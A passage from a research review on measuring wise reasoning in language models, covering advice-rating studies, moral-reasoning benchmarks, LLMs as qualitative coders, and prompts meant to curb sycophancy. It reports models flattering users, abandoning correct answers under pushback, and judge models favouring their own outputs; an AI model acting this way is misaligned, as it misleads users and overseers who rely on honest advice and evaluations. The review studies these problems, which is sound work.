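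Usefulness ratings did not differ significantly when raters judged replies one at a time. Raters who saw both replies together chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The online group chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, the experts 55.5 per cent and the students 51.3 per cent, and only the online group's preference differed significantly from an even split.

A later model, GPT-4o, did better against Appiah. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on fifty Ethicist dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only quality on which GPT-4o had no significant lead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, and it is probably the closest of these qualities to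 wise reasoning.

In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to using crowds as judges because people reading quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. The expert panel that Meincke and colleagues recruited partly addresses this objection, but only eleven of its members compared the two replies directly.

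Readers' opinions also depend on who they think wrote the advice. In a second experiment by the same team, 642 people considered the Ethicist dilemmas. Those who had seen no advice wanted it from an AI in 27.4 per cent of cases. Those who read both replies with the sources labelled preferred the AI's in 46.8 per cent of cases, and those who read them without labels preferred it in 53.7 per cent. The first two groups were asked differently worded questions, which may explain part of the difference between them, but this does not affect the comparison between labelled and unlabelled replies.

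Other studies also found that people's judgments depend on who they think wrote the text. In *Me vs. the machine?*, ChatGPT's advice got better ratings only when participants didn't know its source. Participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whoever the real author was. Professional training did not remove this bias in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, where clinicians could not tell GPT-4's advice from that of experts in a Swedish newspaper but gave higher marks to the advice they believed the experts had written.

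Style can still affect ratings when readers don't know the source. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to the way GPT-4 writes. None of these studies had readers judge whether the adviser admitted what a single letter can't reveal, so they don't measure intellectual humility.

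In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters judged replies to fifty Reddit requests for advice and rated both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-rated human comment. The older GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

Judging replies one at a time can hide a weakness, though, because a reader who sees one reassuring reply can't tell that the model reassures nearly everyone. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* compares human replies to 1,280 Reddit posts with those of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Between 91.3 and 99.8 per cent of the models' replies were mainly reassuring, compared with 46.2 per cent of the human ones. People switched between support, challenge and practical help depending on the situation, and this sensitivity to context is one of the skills in Johnson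 and colleagues' account of wisdom.

People also don't necessarily act on advice they like. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation either alone or after discussing it with a chatbot or another person. People judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups.

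### Which reasons an answer gives

Checking the reasons in an answer comes closest to what Grossmann's coders do. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. In one, a pesticide dealer faces a ban on the products that have supported the family for three generations and poisoned the local rivers. The dealer's father opposes any change, and rival dealers threaten a boycott. The model outputs a decision and the reasons for it.

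Two other language models then match the answer to one or more of four actions written in advance. Each action has a list of about thirteen reasons and considerations, covering consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility. The score for an action is the percentage of its list that the answer covers. If an answer matches several actions, the final score is their weighted average, with a weight of 1.5 for the action that human annotators thought best and 1 for the others. An answer that covers 9 of 12 points for the best action and 6 of 12 for another therefore gets

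(1.5 × 75 + 1 × 50) / 2.5 = 65.

When an answer matches only one action, the weight cancels out, so a model could choose a poor action and still score well by covering the reasons listed for it. This makes D2VBench similar to Grossmann's rubric, which gives no marks for being right.

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the eight models, about 65.6, and Doubao Seed 1.6 had the lowest, about 55.5. The models were better at justifying an action and saying who was responsible (63 to 64) than at explaining how to carry it out (52 to 53). The scoring lists can reward attention to other people's interests, but they have no category for what the adviser doesn't know. Feasibility has no counterpart in Grossmann's scheme and is closer to the Berlin paradigm's procedural knowledge.

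*MoReBench* (2025) uses a separate rubric for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. A model scores higher by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones. The main results are for the models' thinking traces, the reasoning they produce before their final answers, though only summaries of the traces were available for some commercial models. To correct for length, the researchers also report the score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length in characters, which halves the score of a model that averages 2,000 characters.

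On average, the fourteen models satisfied 81 per cent of MoReBench's criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the model-by-model results; those in the paper's text are somewhat lower.) Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32 per cent of the criteria for a helpful outcome, partly because it tended to recommend a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Grossmann's coders might have given it some credit for recommending a compromise. MoReBench covers perspectives well, through the considerations an answer must identify, but answers get credit for humility only where a philosopher happened to write a criterion for it.

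Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. They asked models to write a rubric for each dilemma, as the philosophers had. Rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers' rubrics contained, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72.

Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the human criteria were too narrow or required several things at once, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. This process changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the mean score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than earlier work suggested, at least on tidy dilemmas that ask for explicit analysis.

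The case against the original scores is good, but the new scores hardly separate strong models from weak ones. Under the rewritten criteria, which are looser and may be fairer, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. There is also little human performance to compare with either score. Philosophers' careful answers to thirty of the dilemmas, written for MoReBench, averaged only .53 to .55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

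The finding most relevant to wise reasoning comes from a comparison of eleven models' rubrics with the philosophers' on 100 dilemmas. The models' rubrics had 829 criteria about humility, such as uncertainty or the limits of one's perspective, that the philosophers' lacked, while the philosophers' had 285 that the models' lacked. The models' rubrics were also more likely to require that an answer distinguish fact from assumption, which GPT-4 failed to do when it took the newlywed's account of her husband as settled. These models are much newer than GPT-4, but listing humility as a criterion is easier than showing it while giving advice.

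## Can a language model apply the rubric reliably?

A thorough test of wise reasoning in models would produce far more text than a few research assistants could read. Giving fifty dilemmas to twenty models, ten times each, yields 10,000 answers, and scoring those on five dimensions takes 50,000 judgements. Researchers would therefore like a language model to do the scoring. Models do this fairly well with human-written text, though less well for intellectual humility than for other features. Nobody seems to have published a check of how well they apply a wise-reasoning rubric to model-written text.

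### Coding people's accounts of a conflict

Grossmann's own group ran the most relevant test. *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) compared automated coders with expert human coders on narratives in which 347 Canadian and American adults reflected on a conflict at work. Both coded for features such as intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise.

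The team tried GPT-4 with instructions alone (zero-shot coding) and with a few coded examples added (few-shot coding). They also tried a classifier that combined a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on emotion with logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into classes. RoBERTa is a smaller and older language model than GPT-4.

The automated coders agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of judgements. Their F1 scores were above .85, and the median Cohen's kappa for the best models was .80 (both measures are explained below). Few-shot GPT-4 and the RoBERTa classifier did best, but both were somewhat weaker on intellectual humility. This matters because Grossmann thought GPT-4 and Claude Opus also did worst on humility in the BBC test.

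The University of Waterloo's *AI Coder* is a ready-made tool for this kind of coding. The researcher writes instructions for a feature and can add examples with a short explanation of each. GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini then marks the feature present or absent in each text. For limits of knowledge, the tool gives "I wonder if there's something more going on than what I've been told" as a sample text that shows the feature and "I'm sure I understand the whole situation perfectly" as one that doesn't.

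Those are easy cases. A harder one would be "I don't know them both, but he's obviously controlling her", which admits ignorance but still makes a confident judgment. Marking features present or absent also loses information that Grossmann's coders record. GPT-4's advice to the newlywed scored 2 out of 3 for the search for compromise, and AI Coder would presumably mark both that answer and one that deserved a 3 as "present".

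### What the agreement figures mean

Two coders who both mark a feature present in nearly every text will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the rate at which the coders would agree if each kept their usual proportion of "present" marks but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. By a common convention, values from .61 to .80 count as substantial agreement.

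Suppose two coders read 100 answers for the search for compromise, and each marks it present in 90. They would both say "present" by chance in .9 × .9 = 81 per cent of cases and both say "absent" in .1 × .1 = 1 per cent, so chance agreement is .82. If they actually agree on 86 answers, kappa is (.86 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .22. The counts show why it is so low:

| | Second coder: present | Second coder: absent |
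|---|---|---|
| First coder: present | 83 | 7 |
| First coder: absent | 7 | 3 |

The first coder found ten answers with no search for compromise, and the second coder agreed about only three of them. If each coder had found a search for compromise in half the answers, the same 86 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of .72.

The F1 score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the automated coder's "present" marks that the human coder confirms, and recall is the share of the human's "present" marks that the automated coder also makes. F1 is their harmonic mean:

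F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the first coder in the table is human and the second is a model, precision and recall are both 83/90, so F1 is .92, although kappa is only .22. A program that marked all 100 answers "present" without reading them would have a higher F1, .95, but a kappa of 0. An F1 above .85 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the feature was. The kappa of .80 is the more reassuring of the two results from *Shadows of wisdom*.

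Even that figure may be lower for model answers, because some features could appear in almost all of them. For example, more than nine in ten of the models' replies to Reddit users were mainly reassuring. A coder might be right about 90 per cent of the texts that show a feature and 90 per cent of those that lack it. If half the texts show the feature, the coder's kappa against a perfect human coder is .80. If 95 per cent show it, kappa falls to about .43, although the coder is just as accurate.

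The drop reflects a real problem with the coder's "absent" marks. In 1,000 such answers, 950 show the feature, and the coder wrongly marks it absent in 95 of them. It correctly marks the feature absent in 45 of the other 50. About two-thirds of its "absent" marks (95 of 140) are therefore mistakes, and anyone using them to find out which model neglects compromise would mostly be looking at coding errors.

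### Humility is hard to spot

Language models did much worse at identifying humility in online arguments. In *The Computational Anatomy of Humility*, Guo, Potnis and colleagues (2024) had two people code 350 Reddit posts about religion. The final codebook had seven labels for humility, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and six for arrogance, such as absolutist language. The team then gave the same task to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo.

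The metric was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of different categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. GPT-4 Turbo's best score was .64. Random labels, assigned in proportion to how often the human coders used them, would have scored .51, and the two coders scored .85 against each other. The model thus closed less than two-fifths of the gap between guessing and human agreement. It did better at the simpler task of sorting posts into humble, arrogant and neutral, scoring .70, compared with .32 for guessing and .83 for people.

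The human coders also had trouble applying the labels consistently. Their kappa was .62 when they discussed the posts while coding, but it fell to .35 when they worked independently. After they discussed their disagreements and revised the codebook, it rose to .60 and then .70. The overall figure of .67 covers only the final labels, after the team had dropped or merged many of those that caused disagreement. Humility in a short comment may be ambiguous, in which case a better model would not remove the problem.

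It is hard to say why GPT-4 did much better in one study than in the other. Grossmann's group had people reflect on a conflict, while the Reddit posts averaged about 100 words and came from the middle of arguments. Guo and colleagues also used more and finer labels. Adding examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. Few-shot GPT-4 was among the best coders of the workplace narratives, but examples made GPT-4 Turbo worse on the Reddit posts.

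These are old models, and newer ones have coded other material well. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, a benchmark from June 2026, compares models with two experts who had a detailed codebook and plenty of time. The best models agreed with the experts on 87 to 93 per cent of codes for interviews about humanitarian needs, and gave the same code every time over seven runs. This is encouraging about models' ability to follow a codebook, but the benchmark did not test humility specifically.

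### Agreement between models is not accuracy

An easy way to check an automated coder is to run a second one and see whether they agree. Kim and Mitchell (2026) show in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* that this check can be very misleading. They used two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one of the models behind AI Coder, on classroom dialogues, human rights cases, interview responses and medical abstracts. The copies coded the material independently, then debated the cases they disagreed on for up to three rounds, wrote new rules and coded everything again.

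Agreement between two copies of the same model was above .85 for every dataset and label, but their F1 scores against the existing human labels ranged from .31 to .89, with an average of .68. Two copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows mainly that the model is consistent. Disagreement was more informative, since average accuracy was only .60 when the copies conflicted or one of them labeled the text undecidable. A researcher could send those cases to a person, but that would not catch the mistakes that both copies make.

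Kim and Mitchell also found that coding was more accurate with shorter codebooks and excerpts. This matters here because chatbot answers tend to be long and wise-reasoning rubrics need careful definitions. Cutting an answer into excerpts might help, but a coder who sees only the sentence "he may have his reasons" can't tell whether the rest of the advice takes those reasons seriously.

Model coders may also mark features as present too often. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary judgements, used models to code the reasons given for preferring one text to another. The models were more consistent than people on some interpretive categories, with a kappa of .48 against .34 for comments on voice and naturalness. But they also marked that category as present in many cases where the two human coders had not both done so. Because the human standard required both coders to agree,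 some of the extra marks may have been reasonable.

### From people's text to models' text

A coder that works on people's narratives has learned, or received in its instructions, which words signal a feature when people write. Someone who describes a quarrel with a colleague and adds "I may have missed something" has usually chosen to say so. A chatbot may attach "every situation is different" to advice of any kind. If the coder treats such stock phrases as humility and a trained person wouldn't, its scores will be too high. (Whether the phrases reflect anything in the model is a separate question.)

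Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are humble by human standards, and the coder detects 80 per cent of those. If it wrongly credits 10 per cent of the rest, it will report humility in

.20 × 80 + .80 × 10 = 24 per cent

of answers, which is close to the truth. If polished prose raises the rate of wrong credit to 30 per cent, it will report 40 per cent, twice the true figure. Coding more answers wouldn't help, because a large sample evens out random slips but not an error that always goes in the same direction.

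Researchers have used models to code models' moral reasoning, though not for wisdom. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini coded a random sample of responses on nine dimensions, with each model coding only the others' responses. When the coders disagreed, the study used the code less favourable to its hypothesis. It also set a minimum level of agreement in advance. These precautions are sensible, but they concern agreement among models, which Kim and Mitchell found to be a poor guide to accuracy.

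### Judges that favour their own answers

Letting a model code its own answers risks self-preference, the tendency of a model acting as judge to rate its own output too highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias using twelve models as both writers and judges. As in wise-reasoning coding, the judge decided whether an answer met each criterion.

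The team first used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each judge passed answers that had failed, then divided the rate for its own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that passes 15 per cent of its own failed answers and 10 per cent of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5. Most judges had ratios above 1 on the coding tests, and GPT-5's was about 20. The effect was much smaller for instruction following.

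HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, is a closer parallel to wise reasoning because many of its criteria are subjective. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five models did, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no statistically clear bias, and the two Llama 4 models marked their own failures as passes less often than they did other models' failures. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, which is a concern for a rubric that scores how an adviser talks about a quarrel.

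In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model used as a judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names, the usual remedy with human coders, removed only about 8 per cent of this bias. Judges also favoured other models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves. AI Coder runs on OpenAI's models, so anyone who used it to compare GPT with Claude would be using a judge from the same family as GPT.

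Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. In a study comparing people's wise reasoning with a model's, using that model or a closely related one to score the responses could bias the result against the people.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Barring each model from coding its own answers addresses the bias more directly, but then different coders score different models. If Claude is a strict coder, GPT's answers will look worse than Claude's simply because Claude scored GPT's answers and not its own. Using coders from families outside the comparison avoids this problem, provided they code well enough.

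### What a validation on model answers would need

Before a model applies the rubric, trained people would have to code a sample of model answers and human answers to the same prompts. They should work independently and, as far as the style allows, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Their agreement on each dimension shows how much agreement we can reasonably expect from an automated coder. If two people reach an agreement of only .35 on humility, as Guo and colleagues' coders did when working alone, the rubric needs clearer rules before a model can apply it.

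The sample also needs enough answers that lack each common feature. If 95 per cent of answers propose a compromise, 1,000 answers chosen at random will include only about 50 that don't. Researchers could create more by editing answers. For example, they could delete the sentence that imagines the husband's reasons from a good reply to the newlywed, then check that the score for multiple perspectives drops while the other scores stay the same. They could also insert an empty phrase such as "every marriage is different" and see whether the automated coder gives credit for it when the human coders don't.

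The results should appear separately for each dimension and each model that wrote answers, with the full counts as well as kappa and F1, because a good median could hide poor coding of humility. Comparing the coder's mistakes on answers from its own model family with its mistakes on answers from other models and from people would measure self-preference directly. Matching answers for length would show whether the coder scores answers higher simply for being longer.

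Finally, researchers should develop the coding instructions on one set of answers and test them on another, because instructions adjusted to fit a sample will look more accurate on that sample than they really are. The results apply to one version of one model, so researchers must repeat at least part of the check when the developer replaces that version.

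## Does distanced framing or other prompting make answers wiser?

Some prompts make language models less likely to agree with whatever the user says, and one of these prompts copies a technique that helps people reason more wisely about their own lives. But the experiments on models measure sycophancy or bias, and nobody seems to have scored the answers on a wise-reasoning rubric, so we don't know whether they are wiser. A model that flatters the newlywed less might give her better advice, or it might just disagree with her more without considering her husband's side.

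### Solomon's paradox

People who give their friends sensible advice about marriage may still handle their own marriages badly. Grossmann and Kross call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was known for his wise advice but lacked insight into his own life. They tested it in three experiments with 693 people.

In the first experiment, 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships imagined an infidelity. About half imagined that their own partner had slept with a close friend, and the rest imagined the same thing happening to their best friend. They then rated, from 1 to 7, such things as how much they had considered the other people's perspectives and how important it was to search for a compromise. They also listed ways the relationship might develop, and judges counted these without knowing which version a student had imagined. Students who imagined a friend's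 trouble scored about 1.15 standard deviations higher than those who imagined their own, a very large difference.

The other two experiments also told participants which viewpoint to take. Immersed participants asked themselves "Why am I feeling this way?" and used "I" and "me" as much as possible. Distanced participants used names and third-person pronouns, so a participant named Anna would ask "Why is Anna feeling this way?" One experiment repeated the infidelity story with 120 students. The other had 469 adults, aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, think about a betrayal involving friends or family. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each comparison accounted for (partial eta squared).

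| Comparison | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's problem against one's own, immersed | 12% | 5% |
| One's own problem, distanced against immersed | 6% | 1.5% |
| Someone else's problem against one's own, distanced | 0.4% (not significant) | 0.7% (*p* = .071) |
| Someone else's problem, distanced against immersed | 0.3% (not significant) | 1.8% |

Distancing helped people reason more wisely about their own problems in both experiments, although the effect was small in the larger and more varied sample. It helped older and younger adults about equally. The paper's title says that distancing eliminates the gap, which is less certain. The pooled estimate of the remaining gap was 0.15 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.98 to 1.28), so the data can't rule out a large gap.

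The participants also mostly rated their own reasoning. They wrote essays about their thoughts, but the researchers used these mainly to check which pronouns people had used. So the experiments don't show that a coder would rate a distanced person's account as wiser.

Some people seem not to need an instruction to distance themselves. In *The Wisdom in Virtue* (2017), 623 people in two studies reported how much they endorsed strategies such as taking an outsider's perspective. On average, they endorsed them more for other people's conflicts than for their own, but those who cared most about personal ideals and contributing to others endorsed them about equally for both. This is a correlation, and endorsing a strategy is easier than using it during a quarrel. Still, it suggests that the gap depends partly on what people want from a conflict, as well as on the viewpoint they take.

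### What distance could mean for a model

"Distancing" can mean several things when applied to a language model. The invented prompts below all concern the newlywed from the BBC test, whose husband insists on a shared bedtime.

| Manipulation | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the problem as someone else's | "A woman I know has a husband who insists that they go to bed together. What should she do?" | Whether the user has a personal stake |
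| Asking for an observer's view | "Answer as someone who knows neither of them would." | The standpoint of the answer |
| Referring to the model in the third person | "You are Andrew. What would Andrew tell her?" | How the prompt describes the adviser |

The Andrew prompt looks most like the human technique, since it uses a name in place of "I" or "you". Anna uses her name to gain distance from a betrayal she has imagined as her own. GPT-4, however, is advising the newlywed about a problem that isn't its own, so it is already in the position of the friend. For people in that position, extra distance made no detectable difference in one experiment and a small difference in the other. The human results therefore give little reason to expect much from distancing a model that is advising someone else.

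Something else might serve as a model's "own problem". It could be an answer the model has already given, which it may defend or abandon when a user questions it. It could also be a task the model has to carry out, as when the household agent must decide whether to switch off the wife's lamp. The user is the candidate with the most evidence, because developers train chatbots to satisfy the person they are answering.

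Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, examined this link inside two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They found patterns of internal activity that distinguish replying to someone from continuing a text, then added these patterns to the models' activity. In the trained Gemma model, adding a pattern associated with replying raised a score for validating the user in moral disputes from .50 to .81, while adding one associated with continuing a text lowered it to .41. The same kind of intervention had no consistent effect on the models before chatbot training.

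The team also trained a model on data that always labelled the person it was answering "John". It was about as sycophantic towards people with other names. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy depends on there being someone to answer, whoever that is. If this holds for larger models, a newlywed who writes about "a woman I know" hides her stake in the answer, but the model will still tend somewhat to please her because she is the user.

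### Changing "I" to "they"

Several researchers have tested whether models agree less with an opinion when the prompt puts it in the third person. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, each with a user's wrong opinion about the answer. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" and named an option, the models chose that option 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

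The team then added claims about expertise. In one version the user claimed to be, say, a professor of computer science, and in the other the prompt described a professor and what "they believe". First-person wording produced more sycophancy in all seven models, by an average of 13.6 per cent. It made little difference whether the believer was a beginner or an expert. However, changing the pronoun also changed who held the opinion, so the model had to contradict the user in the first version but only someone the user had mentioned in the second.

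*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a cleaner comparison. It contrasts "I believe" with "the user believes", so the opinion remains the user's own. The researchers put each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, into 11 forms. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. "I believe" drew slightly more sycophantic answers than "the user believes". The difference between asking and asserting was far larger, averaging 24 per cent of the scale, and questions drew almost no sycophancy.

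Dubois and colleagues then tested these differences as remedies. They analysed the grades with an ordered logistic model, in which the difference between two coefficients is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Rewriting "I" as "the user" lowered the coefficient from 1.42 to 1.19, so it multiplied the odds of a higher sycophancy grade by

*e*^(1.19 − 1.42) = *e*^(−0.23) ≈ 0.79.

The table gives the same calculation for each remedy. A lower figure means a larger reduction in sycophancy.

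| Remedy | Coefficient without it | Coefficient with it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite "I" as "the user" | 1.42 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic (same experiment) | 1.42 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic (question experiment) | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Have the model turn the assertion into a question, then answer | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
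| Have another model turn it into a question first | 1.13 | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The newlywed would therefore probably benefit less from writing about herself in the third person than from changing "My husband is controlling" to "Is my husband controlling?" The question leaves both answers open, which is close to what a coder looks for when scoring "limits of knowledge", although the graders in this study scored only flattery and agreement.

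*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) and *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) cite this first-person result but don't test it, so they don't add to the evidence for it. *SyPS* does show how strongly other personal cues can affect an answer. Huang and colleagues presented the same situations to nine open models in eight ways, for example with the user sounding confident, sounding distressed or asking for reassurance.

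The team checked the main effects on a subset of items. Asking for reassurance raised agreement with statements based on unsupported assumptions by about 22 percentage points. It also made the models about 15 points more likely to clear people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Asking for an independent judgment lowered the first rate by about 20 points and the second by about 4, so it helped less with the personal disputes, which most resemble the newlywed's letter. However, the Reddit verdicts aren't necessarily correct, and a model that cleared the user may sometimes have judged better.

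Third-person wording has also reduced a different bias, in simulated opinion surveys. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer political questions as 5,441 invented Americans. All three models chose socially approved answers more often, on average, than real respondents did. Changing the questions from what "you" think to what "this respondent" would think was enough on its own to reliably reduce this gap for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, a fuller rewording that included the third person slightly widened the gap on average, but the increase was not statistically significant.

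At least three explanations fit the reduction. Chapala and colleagues designed the rewording on the idea that models give more approved answers when a prompt seems to evaluate them, but they regard this as only one possible mechanism. The new wording may also make the task clearer, because "this respondent" makes it a prediction about someone else, while "you" could refer to the model. Or the wording may resemble survey reports in the training data and so make typical survey answers more likely, without any distancing. Calls for honesty or objectivity do not always help. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to value logic and objectivity widened its gap, and so did assuring it that nobody would judge its answers.

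None of these explanations involves wisdom. If a model's first answers are more tolerant than those of real respondents, a successful correction makes the simulated respondents less tolerant. That is useful in a survey, but it doesn't show that the model has considered more perspectives or become more aware of what it doesn't know.

### Calling the model Andrew

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to copying human self-distancing. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, includes debates in which the model must defend an assigned position. The user objects in the same words each time, without giving a reason. The score is the number of rounds, out of five, before the model abandons its position. One prompt addresses the model as "you" and encourages independent thinking. Another has it reason as "Andrew", an idea the researchers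 took from Kross's work on distanced self-talk.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | "You" prompt | "Andrew" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 1.10 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 2.81 | 4.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 3.27 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

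The Andrew prompt greatly improved the scores of the two weakest models in the table. For several others, the gain depends on which prompt it is compared with. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.83 with the Andrew prompt and 3.91 with the "you" prompt, but it scored 4.85 with an ordinary prompt. The three commercial models had little room to improve, and the differences among the prompts tested on them were not statistically significant.

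The effect also didn't carry over well to other tasks. When users' questions contained a hidden stereotype, a plain instruction against sycophancy usually helped more than the Andrew prompt. GPT-4o resisted for 1.78 rounds with the Andrew prompt and 2.97 with the plain instruction. When users' questions rested on a false belief, no prompt had a clear advantage. Even the large gains in debate may have little to do with distance, since staying in character may itself help the model hold its position. Giving the character a name but still addressing it as "you" would help separate the two explanations.

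The debate score is a poor measure of wise reasoning. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, points out that the user in SYCON-Bench never offers a valid reason for the model to change its position. A model that ignored good arguments would therefore score as well as one that resisted only unsupported pressure. Grossmann's coders look for openness to change and to other perspectives, and a debater who repeats an assigned claim five times shows neither. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that methods for reducing sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to update.

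A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give several models each letter in its original form and with each of the three kinds of distancing, and trained coders could score the answers. To hide the condition from the coders, researchers would have to change the pronouns first, because a reply to a retold letter uses "she" where a reply to the original uses "you". A comparison prompt of similar length but unrelated to distance would show whether any added text has the same effect.

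### Asking a model to check itself

Other prompts ask the model to examine its reasoning, with or without a change of viewpoint. *SWAY* tests one of these against a plain instruction on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. Each model answered contested yes-or-no questions twice, once with a hint that the answer was yes and once with a hint that it was no. The sycophancy score is the logarithm (base 10) of a ratio:

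*S* = log [*P*(yes, given a hint of yes) / *P*(yes, given a hint of no)].

If a model answers yes to 60 per cent of questions when the hint is yes and 30 per cent when the hint is no, it scores log 2, or about 0.30. A model unaffected by the hints scores 0. The full formula adds a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero.

Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some of them a little and made others more sycophantic. It helped least when the user sounded most certain. Bhalla and Gligorić then gave the models ten worked examples of a five-step procedure: identify what the user is suggesting, consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, consult general knowledge, set the suggestion aside, and then decide. When users sounded highly certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40, a ratio of about 25 to 1, to 0.02, or almost no effect.

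Considering the opposite partly resembles considering multiple perspectives, and the size of this effect is encouraging. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to resist users' hints, and the procedure made it answer against them more often. An adviser that contradicts the newlywed because she sounds sure has thought no more about her husband than one that agrees with her. The test also allowed only yes or no as a final answer, which ruled out a compromise.

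Psychologists have long used a shorter version of this technique, asking people why they might be wrong. Thomas Hills tried it on language models in *Could you be wrong* (2025). He used prompts known to bring out discriminatory bias or poor awareness of a model's own limits, and a new case in which a model left out evidence, then asked "could you be wrong?" after the model answered. He ran each case more than ten times and reports that the responses were of a consistent kind.

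These demonstrations have no control group, and all of them start from answers with a known fault, so they don't show what the same question does after a good answer. Sun and colleagues found that when a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the chatbot versions of Gemma and Llama abandoned it about 75 and 72 per cent of the time. These are small models from 2024, and the challenge is stronger than Hills's question because it tells the model that the user disagrees. Still, admitting error shows intellectual humility only if it depends on whether there was an error. If a model retracts good and bad advice equally readily, a coder who sees only the retraction may wrongly credit it with humility.

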